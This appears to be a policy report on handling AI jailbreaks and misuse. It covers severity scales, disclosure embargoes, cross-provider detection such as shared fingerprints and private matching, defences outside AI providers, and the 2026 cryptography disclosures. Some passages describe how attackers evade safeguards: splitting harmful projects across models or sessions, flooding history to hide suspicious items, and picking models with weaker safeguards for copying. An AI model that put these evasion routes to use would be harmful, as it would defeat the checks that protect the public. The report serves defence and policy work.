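On Anthropic's CJS scale, the finding is informational (CJS-0). On Hayum's, it has the highest rating on one axis and the lowest on three, and an official would have to decide how much the high rating matters. That rating could matter a great deal later. If the method still works on a more capable model, the capability gain may jump as soon as that model is released, and the method is so broad that it would probably cover the new abilities too. A company that uses the CJS scale should therefore keep its CJS-0 reports and retest the methods on each new model.

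The scales also differ in how they rate a method that keeps working through long tasks. Hayum rates this as depth. Anthropic's scale counts it only indirectly, as greater ease of weaponization, when the model does more of the attacker's work. Since models now complete long tasks without help, a later version of Anthropic's scale should probably rate depth separately.

Unlike the other two scales, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, which determines who needs to hear about it. It calls this the "blast radius" and gives a higher score to a wider one. A coordinator could use the CJS level to decide how urgent a report is and 0DIN's count to decide whom to notify.

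Hayum also proposes responses for different levels of severity, which Anthropic's draft does not specify. In the mildest cases, the company would patch the jailbreak. In more serious cases, it could make broader changes to its safeguards, then limit access to people with a verified identity, and finally withdraw the model from the public. The government could also protect the likely targets, for example by helping to secure computer systems if the jailbreak let many more people carry out cyberattacks. In the Fable 5 episode, the government went almost directly to withdrawal while the severity was still in dispute.

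Under Hayum's plan, the National Security Agency and CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) would receive reports, reproduce each method and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would also decide when the public could learn about a method, and meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Government testers could command more attention than a volunteer project. But some researchers, especially those outside the United States, may be unwilling to give a working method to an intelligence agency, and would be more likely to trust an independent body such as CERT/CC.

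Developers may now be moving toward a common scale. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the proposal may build on Anthropic's draft. No developer appears to have published grades on either scale for jailbreaks of its own models.

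The Forum's model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams wanted these systems because a severity score doesn't cover the likelihood of an attack or how to respond. A jailbreak scale will probably need similar additions, and Hayum's list of responses is an early attempt at an equivalent of SSVC.

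### Leaks and telling recipients in stages

Each additional recipient of a report makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the method during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is then 1 − 0.98^n, which is 11% for six recipients, roughly the number of leading developers, and 55% for 40. A coordinator could easily reach 40 by adding cloud providers, hosts of open-weight models and integrators.

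Telling recipients in stages lowers the risk of a leak because most of them know about the method for less time. Suppose the embargo lasts 60 days and each recipient's 2% risk builds up evenly. If six developers hear on the first day and the other 34 recipients hear ten days before publication, the chance of a leak falls from 55% to 21%. A leak in those last ten days would also do less harm, since the six developers will probably have finished their repairs.

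The drawback is that the 34 have only ten days to do what the developers did in 60. Giving them 30 days raises the chance of a leak to 37%. How long they should get depends on what they have to do. An integrator that only needs to confirm that its supplier's repair has arrived may manage in ten days, but a company that hosts an open-weight model and has to retrain its own classifier probably needs longer.

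Someone else may also find the method during the embargo. If independent discovery takes 90 days on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of it happening within 60 days is 49%. Taking this into account, the method would stay secret for the full 60 days in 41% of cases with staged notice, with ten days for the later group, and in 23% if all 40 recipients heard at once. Staging helps considerably, but plans should not depend on the method staying secret.

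Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would notify every affected developer simultaneously. This is fairer than staged notice, because a company that hears first can repair its model while its competitors remain exposed, and can advertise the difference. The two approaches can be combined if the coordinator tells all the leading developers together and staggers only the notices to companies further along the chain. With six developers, telling them all at once means accepting the 11% chance of a leak.

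A coordinator can reduce the risk of a leak further by leaving out organisations that won't act. If ten of the 40 recipients would never install a fix, notifying them early protects nobody, and leaving them out lowers the chance of a leak from 55% to 45% when the others are all notified at once. The coordinator would need evidence that an organisation won't act, such as how it handled earlier reports. CERT/CC's shared workspace would also need some changes, because later recipients in a single discussion could read everything the earlier ones had written.

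Later recipients may not need the method. A host can start testing its filters from a general description, and an integrator can install a repair without knowing what it blocks. But a repair can reveal the method. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out how to attack software by studying its patch, and a signature that lists characteristic phrases from a jailbreak would be at least as revealing. A retrained classifier that stays on the developer's servers reveals much less, so developers can safely install theirs first. Signatures that many companies have to copy should go out late in the embargo, when a leak would give attackers only a few days' advantage.

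## Pooling information to detect misuse across providers

Providers can learn from a private report how an attack method works, but not who is using it. Finding those people is harder when they split their work across several companies' models. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for the remaining tasks. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and shared the relevant findings with those companies.

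OpenAI also reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to use several AI models. For example, a probably Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for a separate video model. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that Anthropic had recently flagged an actor OpenAI had disrupted earlier. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how such actors use any one model.

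Companies can pool information to combine signals too weak for any of them to notice alone. Suppose three companies each investigate when 50 new accounts share a payment card, and a fraud ring uses one card to open 40 accounts at each. None of them investigates, although together they have seen 120 accounts on that card.

A harmful project split into harmless-looking tasks is harder to detect, because the companies would have to combine information about the work itself. *Magnet* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which one person spreads a project over many separate sessions. An existing detector compresses earlier sessions into a summary, but a few suspicious items can get lost among many harmless ones, and an attacker can make this worse by flooding the history with duplicates. Magnet instead keeps a permanent list of the components a person has obtained, and harmless or repeated sessions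 add nothing to it.

Extending that list across companies would require each one to disclose what its users had obtained. If entries are never removed, the list could also implicate a chemist or security engineer after years of legitimate work. *Magnet* recommends tracking intent separately from capability, which might help in such cases.

### What companies could share

Most information that helps another company detect misuse also reveals something about users or about the sender's defences.

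| What a company shares | What the recipient can do with it | What it reveals about users | What it reveals about defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of a known method, such as a signature | Search its records and block repeats | Little, unless the text comes from a real request | Which wordings the sender can recognise |
| Account signals, such as payment details or network addresses | Find the same person's other accounts | Who they are and which companies they use | Which traces give an account away |
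| Test data, such as prompts with the correct decision for each | Check its own safeguards | Little, if staff wrote the prompts | Where the sender draws the line between allowed and forbidden requests |
| Classifier training data | Train a classifier against the method | Possibly a great deal, if it includes real conversations | What the sender's classifier has probably learned, and what it hasn't |

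Companies can protect users by sharing artificial examples, but these may not resemble what real offenders write. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, notes that AI providers have a unique view of how offenders misuse their platforms. It urges them to join programmes that share adversarial prompts, such as one run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group.

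### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The best-known formal arrangement of this kind is a voluntary agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions earlier trials in which the Forum briefed researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports.

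The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models or their safeguards, including jailbreaks and tampering with training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of the likely attackers and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or models acting autonomously.

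The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow, focusing on national security and public safety. The dating-app fraud doesn't clearly fit any of the categories, so Anthropic may have shared those findings through other contacts.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all limited to safety and security. Members may use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, plan for incidents, evaluate models, improve safeguards, find weaknesses in their own systems, do safety research, write safety guidance and develop models more safely, which includes generating synthetic training data to close a known safety gap. A member could therefore train a classifier on a jailbreak that a competitor shared, but could not use the competitor's findings to make a better commercial product.

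The same brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, three terms people often confuse. Companies share information continually and in all directions, usually before anything has gone wrong. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority, normally required by law, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

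Suppose a company discovers that someone is using its model to break into hospitals. Closing the accounts is part of the response, and notifying the government is reporting. Sending the attacker's network addresses to the other five members, so that they can check their own services, is information sharing. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report, so it recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other minor events.

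The public has little evidence of how well the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It did not describe the improvements or say how much members shared, how fast recipients acted, or whether one member's information had helped another find an attacker. The Forum promised further updates over the coming months, but in September the February update was still the newest item on its news list.

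A low volume of sharing would not necessarily mean failure. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that sharing should concentrate on information people can act on, so that important signals don't get lost. But most of the examples the Forum has given, such as jailbreak collections and test data, help each company improve its own safeguards. They do not show that members combine their records to find misuse that none could see alone.

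The agreement also leaves out many companies whose services an attacker could use, including SpaceXAI, the Chinese developers and most hosts of open-weight models. In February the Forum planned to try sharing information with other leading developers, and in May it was still working on this.

### Sharing signs of large-scale copying

The clearest public evidence of pooled detection concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors covertly distil theirs through fraudulent accounts.

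Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looked harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. In some cases, other companies confirmed they had seen the same actors. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with AI companies, authorities and cloud providers, through which the account networks had also reached Claude.

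In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect copying of their models. Anthropic has confirmed that it shares such information, but its statement does not mention the Forum, and the Forum's May brief does not mention copying. In June, Meserole described copying as a security threat and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share about it under antitrust and export-control law.

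Sharing information has not stopped the copying. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, although better detection may account for part of the increase. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. A shared list of accounts can therefore become outdated within days.

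Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. They used the other company's model to solve hacking exercises and Claude mainly to grade its answers.

AI companies probably have more reason than usual to cooperate against the copying of their models. Anthropic argues that copied models lack the original's safeguards, but copying also threatens the business of every company involved. Companies may be less willing to pool information about misuse that mainly harms other people.

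### Fingerprints for images and for prompts

Online platforms have shared data for many years to detect known images of child sexual abuse. The best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. It creates a numerical fingerprint, or hash, of an image by shrinking it to a standard size, removing the colour, dividing it into a grid and measuring how the brightness varies within each part.

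Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States give companies fingerprints of images that people have confirmed as abuse. A company can calculate the fingerprint of each new upload and look for a close match, without receiving the original image. Resizing or compressing a picture changes the fingerprint only slightly, whereas changing a single pixel would completely change an ordinary cryptographic hash.

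False matches are very rare, at about one in 50 billion by Farid's estimate. Missed images are a bigger problem, because heavy editing can defeat the match and a new image has no fingerprint on the list. In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 reached the site before Facebook removed them. Facebook also added more than 800 visibly different versions to a fingerprint database it shared with other platforms.

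Text is much easier to disguise than video. An edited video still has to show the same events, but a reworded jailbreak may not share a single phrase with the original. This is why rewording weakened Maiorano's pattern filter. Context also matters more for text, since a phrase from a jailbreak may appear in a research paper or a defender's question.

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, tried to solve the rewording problem by making fingerprints from a prompt's meaning. Their system, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

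1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. A language model converts the text into a list of numbers, in one version 768, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system keeps only whether each number is positive, which leaves 768 ones and zeros (bits).
4. It flips some of the bits at random to make the original text harder to recover.

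The service that detected the attack sends this fingerprint to the others. They compare it with fingerprints of their own stored prompts, count how many bits differ, and report only the number of close matches.

The system flips each bit with probability 1/(e^α + 1), and a smaller α gives more privacy. At α = 2, it flips about 92 of the 768 bits, or 12%. Gill and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false matches and has a maximum of 1. On fully paraphrased attacks, their system scored 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older text-fingerprinting method. At α = 0.25, which flips about 336 bits, the score fell to 0.65.

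In a test with equal numbers of matching attacks and unrelated harmless pairs, the system found 95% of the matching pairs, and 92% of the matches it reported were correct. This implies that it matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, searching a million harmless prompts would produce about 80,000 false matches.

Gill and colleagues also hid attacks among up to 100,000 prompts and looked for the closest entries. The system found the right one 79.2% of the time, about 93% as often as a method with no privacy protection. But a real service's records may not contain the attack, and a search for the closest entry would still return a result.

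The privacy guarantee is weaker than the value of α suggests. α limits what a single bit can reveal, and the limits for all the bits in a fingerprint add up to 768 × 2 = 1,536. Privacy researchers usually look for a total below about 10. In practice, the protection depends on how hard it is to turn a fingerprint back into text. But someone who already suspects what the prompt was can calculate its fingerprint and check whether it matches.

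### Private matching

Guessing is an even bigger problem for account details. Two companies could exchange hashes of phone numbers to find people they have both banned. But there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so either company could hash all of them within minutes and recover the numbers on the other's list.

Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, prevents this. In one version, both companies use the same public function, h, to turn each phone number, x, into another number, h(x). Company A raises the result to a secret power, a, and company B raises its own results to a secret power, b. They then exchange lists, and each applies its secret to what it received. Because

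(h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a

a phone number on both lists ends up as the same value, whichever company started. The companies do the arithmetic in a system where it is easy to raise a number to a power but practically impossible to work backwards to the secret. Neither can test guesses without the other's help.

If the companies have lists of 5,000 and 8,000 banned accounts with 60 phone numbers in common, they learn those 60 numbers and the length of each other's list. They could then exchange more information about just those 60 accounts.

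Basic private matching doesn't stop a company from adding the phone numbers of people it never banned to its list, to find out whether a competitor had banned them. If the competitor's list covered all its customers, the company could identify them in the same way. Basic private matching also finds only identical entries, so it suits phone numbers and payment cards better than reworded prompts. Private methods for finding similar entries exist, but they need more computing power and, like any other comparison of similar texts, can produce false matches.

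### How a second provider changes the false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 10 million people have accounts at two providers, and 100 of them are malicious. Each provider's detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. One provider alone would flag 90 malicious users and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The companies could instead act only on users whom both detectors flag. If the detectors make their errors independently, both will flag 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 malicious users and 0.001 × 0.001 × 10 million = 10 harmless ones. The companies miss nine more malicious users than they would with one detector, but they avoid nearly all the false alarms. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each case, review time falls from about 3,400 hours to 30.

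| Rule and assumptions | Malicious users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Either provider | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both, but the same harmless group often triggers both | 81 | 2,500 | 3% |
| Both, with independent errors but few malicious accounts linked | 16 | 10 | 62% |

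The fourth row shows what happens when the detectors' errors are not independent. Suppose 10,000 of the harmless users do legitimate security work, and each detector flags half of them. They account for 5,000 of each provider's 10,000 false alarms. Both detectors will flag the same 2,500 or so security workers, but only two or three other harmless users. A second flag is almost useless unless the companies know who the security workers are. The two flags also aren't independent if one company became suspicious only because the other had warned it.

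In the last row, only half the malicious users have accounts at both providers, and the providers can link the accounts of 40% of those users. That leaves 20 people, and the detectors together catch about 16 of them. The number of false alarms stays the same, because harmless users have less reason to hide that two accounts are theirs.

In practice, accounts are difficult to link. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing requests meant to copy a model with unrelated customers' requests. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so linking that account to others would have identified the business they stole it from. If two providers flag the same business, it may only mean that a thief has stolen its keys to both.

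Requiring two flags also doesn't help with projects split into harmless-looking tasks. If splitting the work lowers each detector's catch rate from 90% to 5%, both detectors will flag the same person only 0.25% of the time. To catch these projects, the companies would have to compare users' actual requests, which exposes far more about users than exchanging flags does.

### Privacy law and missing records

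Privacy rules can stop services from sharing prompts even within one company. Gill and colleagues give the example of a business assistant and a consumer chatbot that operate under separate data rules. When one detects an attack, it cannot send the prompt to the other, where the same attack may go unnoticed for months.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. The GDPR recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but the company may share only what is necessary and must weigh that interest against users' rights. Sharing the details of a payment card used in a confirmed fraud is easier to justify than sharing the conversations of someone whom a classifier has flagged once. The GDPR may still apply if the company replaces names with codes or digital fingerprints, because the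 data may still be traceable to a person.

The records of a malicious account can also contain innocent people's data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Those customers thought they were using a Chinese company's model, and their requests included confidential business documents and working passwords. Sharing the full records with other companies would have spread that material further.

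A mistaken flag does more damage when companies share it, because the user could lose access to every leading model at once. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Companies could reduce the danger by treating a shared flag as a prompt to examine their own evidence, including the reason the flag was raised, and deleting it after a set time.

Providers can pool only the records they have. AWS does not share its Bedrock customers' prompts with Anthropic, so AWS would have to take part directly. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider has a record of its use. In some experiments in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a weak model handed harmless-looking parts of a task to a leading model and completed the rest itself. If the weak model runs privately, the providers' combined records contain only the harmless-looking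 parts. The first sign of misuse may then be a fraudulent email, an attack on a computer network or an order for dangerous materials.

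## Defences outside the AI provider

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for an AI company to close. But a model's answer rarely does much harm by itself. A hacker also needs a system with an unrepaired flaw, a fraudster needs a victim who can send money, and someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs materials. Other organisations control those things, and their checks add to the AI company's own safeguards.

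### The case for working downstream

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that governments should put most of their effort into such checks. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, claims that developers' safeguards are only modestly effective because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Skilled users can also turn to retrained open-weight models, which lose little of their ability, and those already public are good enough for many kinds of misuse. Banning them would not stop criminals, who can easily get copies. Rescorla concludes that skilled or well-funded people will use AI for whatever they like, so defenders have to limit the consequences.

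The claim about developers' safeguards is too pessimistic for some hosted models, such as Fable 5, whose safeguards held up well in testing before its release. The conclusion still holds wherever an open-weight model is good enough for the task, because an attacker who fails with Fable 5 can switch to that model. Safeguards on hosted models matter more for the newest abilities, which open-weight models still lack.

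The argument also concerns skilled users, and most people aren't skilled. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), from the Washington advocacy group ARI, describes security as making attacks difficult, expensive or risky enough that most people give up or fail. Suppose 1,000 people try to use AI for fraud. A hundred can run an open-weight model, and the other 900 rely on hosted models that refuse 90% of them. Banks then stop half of the remaining 190 frauds, so 95 succeed. That number would be 500 without the hosted models' safeguards and 190 without the banks' checks.

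By that count, the safeguards on the models do more good. But if each skilled fraudster steals 100 times as much as an unskilled one, removing those safeguards raises total losses by only 8%, while removing the banks' checks doubles them. Rescorla's conclusion is stronger for harms caused by a few capable people than for those caused by many ordinary people.

Rescorla partly accepts this for sexual images made without the subject's consent, and recommends that mainstream AI services and social networks restrict them because that could greatly reduce their number. But the evidence is mixed, and Rescorla cites research suggesting that when Mr. Deepfakes, a large site for such images, closed in 2025, activity moved to other sites and did not fall overall.

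The argument also needs downstream checks that work, and these vary a great deal.

### Software owners

To stop an AI-assisted break-in, the software's developer has to fix the flaw and everyone who runs the software has to install the fix. Developers increasingly check their code with the same kind of AI that attackers use. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

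Rescorla warns against generalising from Firefox, because Mozilla had early access to Mythos. Most developers don't get a head start, and attackers with similar tools will probably find many of the same flaws before users have installed the patches. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, says in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) that AI is not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. The article also cites a Google report that attackers use AI to study security patches and work out which flaws they fix. Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger for anyone who has not installed it.

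The completeness of this protection cannot be expressed as a single figure, because each flaw affects different systems and each operator decides when to install a repair. Large vendors can push updates to millions of users. Old, unmaintained software gets no repairs, and many hospitals and power companies have little money or staff to install them. Rescorla would have governments prioritize critical systems like those in hospitals and power companies, along with widely used open-source software that no large company supports.

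A more ambitious option is to have AI rewrite old programs in languages that prevent whole classes of flaw. Developers used Anthropic's Fable model to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust, a safer language, in less than two weeks. Rescorla considers it an open question whether such rewrites improve security, because engineers can't carefully review so much new code and have to trust the model that wrote it.

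### Suppliers of DNA and hazardous materials

Firms that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible reason to buy it. Sellers of hazardous chemicals can check their customers in a similar way. These checks apply regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen both orders and customers, and the consortium has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That estimate is several years old and comes from the industry. It is also a poor measure of protection against a determined buyer, who needs only one firm that doesn't screen. As of 2025, most countries left screening up to the firms. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on the premises, and DNA made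 that way isn't screened unless the manufacturer builds a check into the machine.

Rescorla notes that AI might help people design variants of known toxins or pathogens that are harder to detect, or agents that are mostly new. Screening against a list of known dangerous sequences protects less well against these, so the firms and the scientists who maintain the lists would have to keep improving them as biological AI models improve.

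Checks on materials help most when materials are what an attacker lacks. Rescorla gives the example of two physicists who designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only published literature. Getting nuclear material is harder than designing the weapon, so controlling that material is a strong defence against nuclear weapons, whatever an AI model can explain.

Many of the starting materials for chemical and biological weapons are easy to obtain, but the laboratory work is difficult and sometimes dangerous. An AI model might help most with this work, and there is already some evidence that models can outperform experts in answering questions about biological laboratory technique. Controls on materials are therefore weakest for the weapons where an AI model's help may matter most. Rescorla still expects defence to take place largely in the physical world, including through police and intelligence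 work, because people building such weapons are unlikely to obey restrictions on AI models.

### Platforms, phone networks and banks

Social networks can limit how far deceptive material spreads, and banks can limit what a fraudster earns from it. A platform might look for signs that AI made a video, but according to Rescorla the best detectors have very high error rates. Some AI companies add invisible watermarks to the images their models produce, but people have found ways to remove these watermarks, and open-weight models can produce images without them.

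Rescorla prefers to label authentic material. Under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera adds a digital signature to each picture, and editing programs record later changes. A viewer can then trace the picture back to the device. But as of July 2026, iPhones did not add these labels, and only the most recent of Google's phones did. No web browser displayed them, and messaging apps and social networks often removed them. A viewer can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing label. Even with wider use, someone who extracted the signing key from one camera could label a fake as real.

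Fraud by imitation is harder to check because it often happens in a private call. In one 2025 case, a mother paid $15,000 after a caller used a deepfake to pose as her daughter and claimed to be in legal trouble. Phone networks can often confirm the number a call comes from, which helps when a criminal fakes the daughter's number, but not when the caller claims to have lost her phone and borrowed another.

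The victim's bank may have the last chance to intervene. It can delay an unusual payment, ask the customer about it or compare the recipient's name with the name on the account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this comparison since October 2025. The comparison catches a payment to an account in the wrong name, but not one from a frightened parent who has agreed to pay a stranger. Rescorla doesn't expect a complete solution to this kind of fraud, because similar tricks worked before AI.

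### Harms with no good check afterwards

Critics of relying on downstream defence can point out that nobody outside the AI company can prevent some harms. A fake sexual image of a pupil can cause harm in a private group chat that no moderator sees. A DNA firm's check may miss a new pathogen, and health services would then be treating victims after an attack. In such cases, a refusal by the model may be one of the few chances to stop the harm early, even if it stops only people who wouldn't know how to run another model.

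Slowing access to a dangerous ability can also give other organisations time to prepare, if they use that time. Camera makers will need years to add signatures to most new phones, and people will take longer to replace their old ones. Rescorla's argument allows for this benefit, and implies that a delay at the AI company is most useful when someone downstream has a specific protection to finish and a date for finishing it.

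### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case shows why such a delay is valuable but hard to use. According to AP's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026), the two companies' unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics used to encrypt information online. Encryption protects bank accounts, private messages and hospital records.

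Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The companies wrote that the weaknesses had always been present in the mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

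Outsiders know little about OpenAI's and Anthropic's nonpublic cryptography research. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or only show them to be weaker than people had assumed. Experts told Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly to newer methods.

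The US standards agency, NIST, has already approved "post-quantum" cryptographic methods, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. On 2 December, NSA (2026) told the owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

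Neither AI company can apply this remedy for everyone else, because encryption needs at least two participants. A website can't use a new method with a browser that doesn't support it, and a separate organisation called a certificate authority has to vouch for the website's identity. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reported that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, already used post-quantum protection to agree on encryption keys. Those connections still relied on older methods to prove the website's identity.

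Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for completing the move to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027. Finding everything that needs changing is a large job. *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes an AI tool the company had been building to search its own code for uses of cryptography. Smaller organisations have to make the same inventory, usually with fewer engineers. Some equipment can't be updated because its maker built the older cryptography into the hardware, and the NSA warns that owners may have to replace it.

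A few companies can push many others to act. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reported that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one kind of certificate authority key on 15 March 2027. Affected websites will need new certificates by then, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February. Browsers don't have similar influence over factory controllers or hospitals' internal networks.

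The case fits the definition of a complementary safeguard, because neither restricting the findings nor changing the encryption is enough alone. Restricting the findings protects everyone for now, but the companies note that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could do so fairly soon. Changing the encryption would end the danger for future messages, but it will take many organisations a year or more, and until then they depend on the findings staying secret.

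Changing the encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. According to NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they are able to. Cryptographers often use a simple rule, associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca, to decide when this matters. Some information will be exposed if

x + y > z

where x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long the change will take, and z is how long until an attacker can break the old method. If a hospital needs two years to change its systems and its records must stay private for ten, an attack that becomes possible at any time in the next 12 years will expose some of them. Finishing a year sooner shortens that period only to 11 years, although it also reduces the number of records an attacker could have copied.

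### What secrecy costs the people who must act

Withholding the details made it harder for operators to judge how urgent the change was. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how rumours replaced official information. NIST's only statement named no affected method. The NSA gave the most useful technical information, but many cryptographers distrust the agency because it also breaks codes. Mozilla, which has to prepare a browser used by millions of people, said nobody had shared the discovery with it, according to The Hacker News.

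Operators can install the replacement without knowing the weakness, so secrecy needn't stop the repair. It mostly affects the order in which they replace systems. A bank that knew which of its systems were exposed could change those first and give the rest more time. Without that knowledge, it has to treat every older method as suspect. One compromise is to tell operators privately which systems to change first, but with so many operators this information would probably leak.

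Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, worries that panic will produce a huge upgrade without the years of planning and testing that went into correcting how computers stored dates before the year 2000. A rushed change costs more and can take important systems offline. The NSA and two other US agencies tried to calm the public by stating that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but they also urged companies to upgrade quickly. Operators could reasonably have been unsure how fast to move.

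### The cost of repairing everything at once

Several outages in November 2026 had already shown how changes to computer systems can go wrong. On 11 November, a failed server upgrade helped bring down Microsoft's email and other workplace services worldwide. Microsoft traced the outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing that summer. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. On 17 November, an internal update disrupted Apple's services.

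An internal NSA network for classified messages also went offline that day. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the repair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws, and officials had issued an alert in October telling operators to install the repairs. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. The NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", which doesn't necessarily contradict Clayton, since scheduled maintenance can include security repairs.

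The NSA outage is the only one of these that an official publicly linked to fixing flaws AI had helped find. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. The outages are better evidence that any large change carries risk than that AI is causing a wave of failures.

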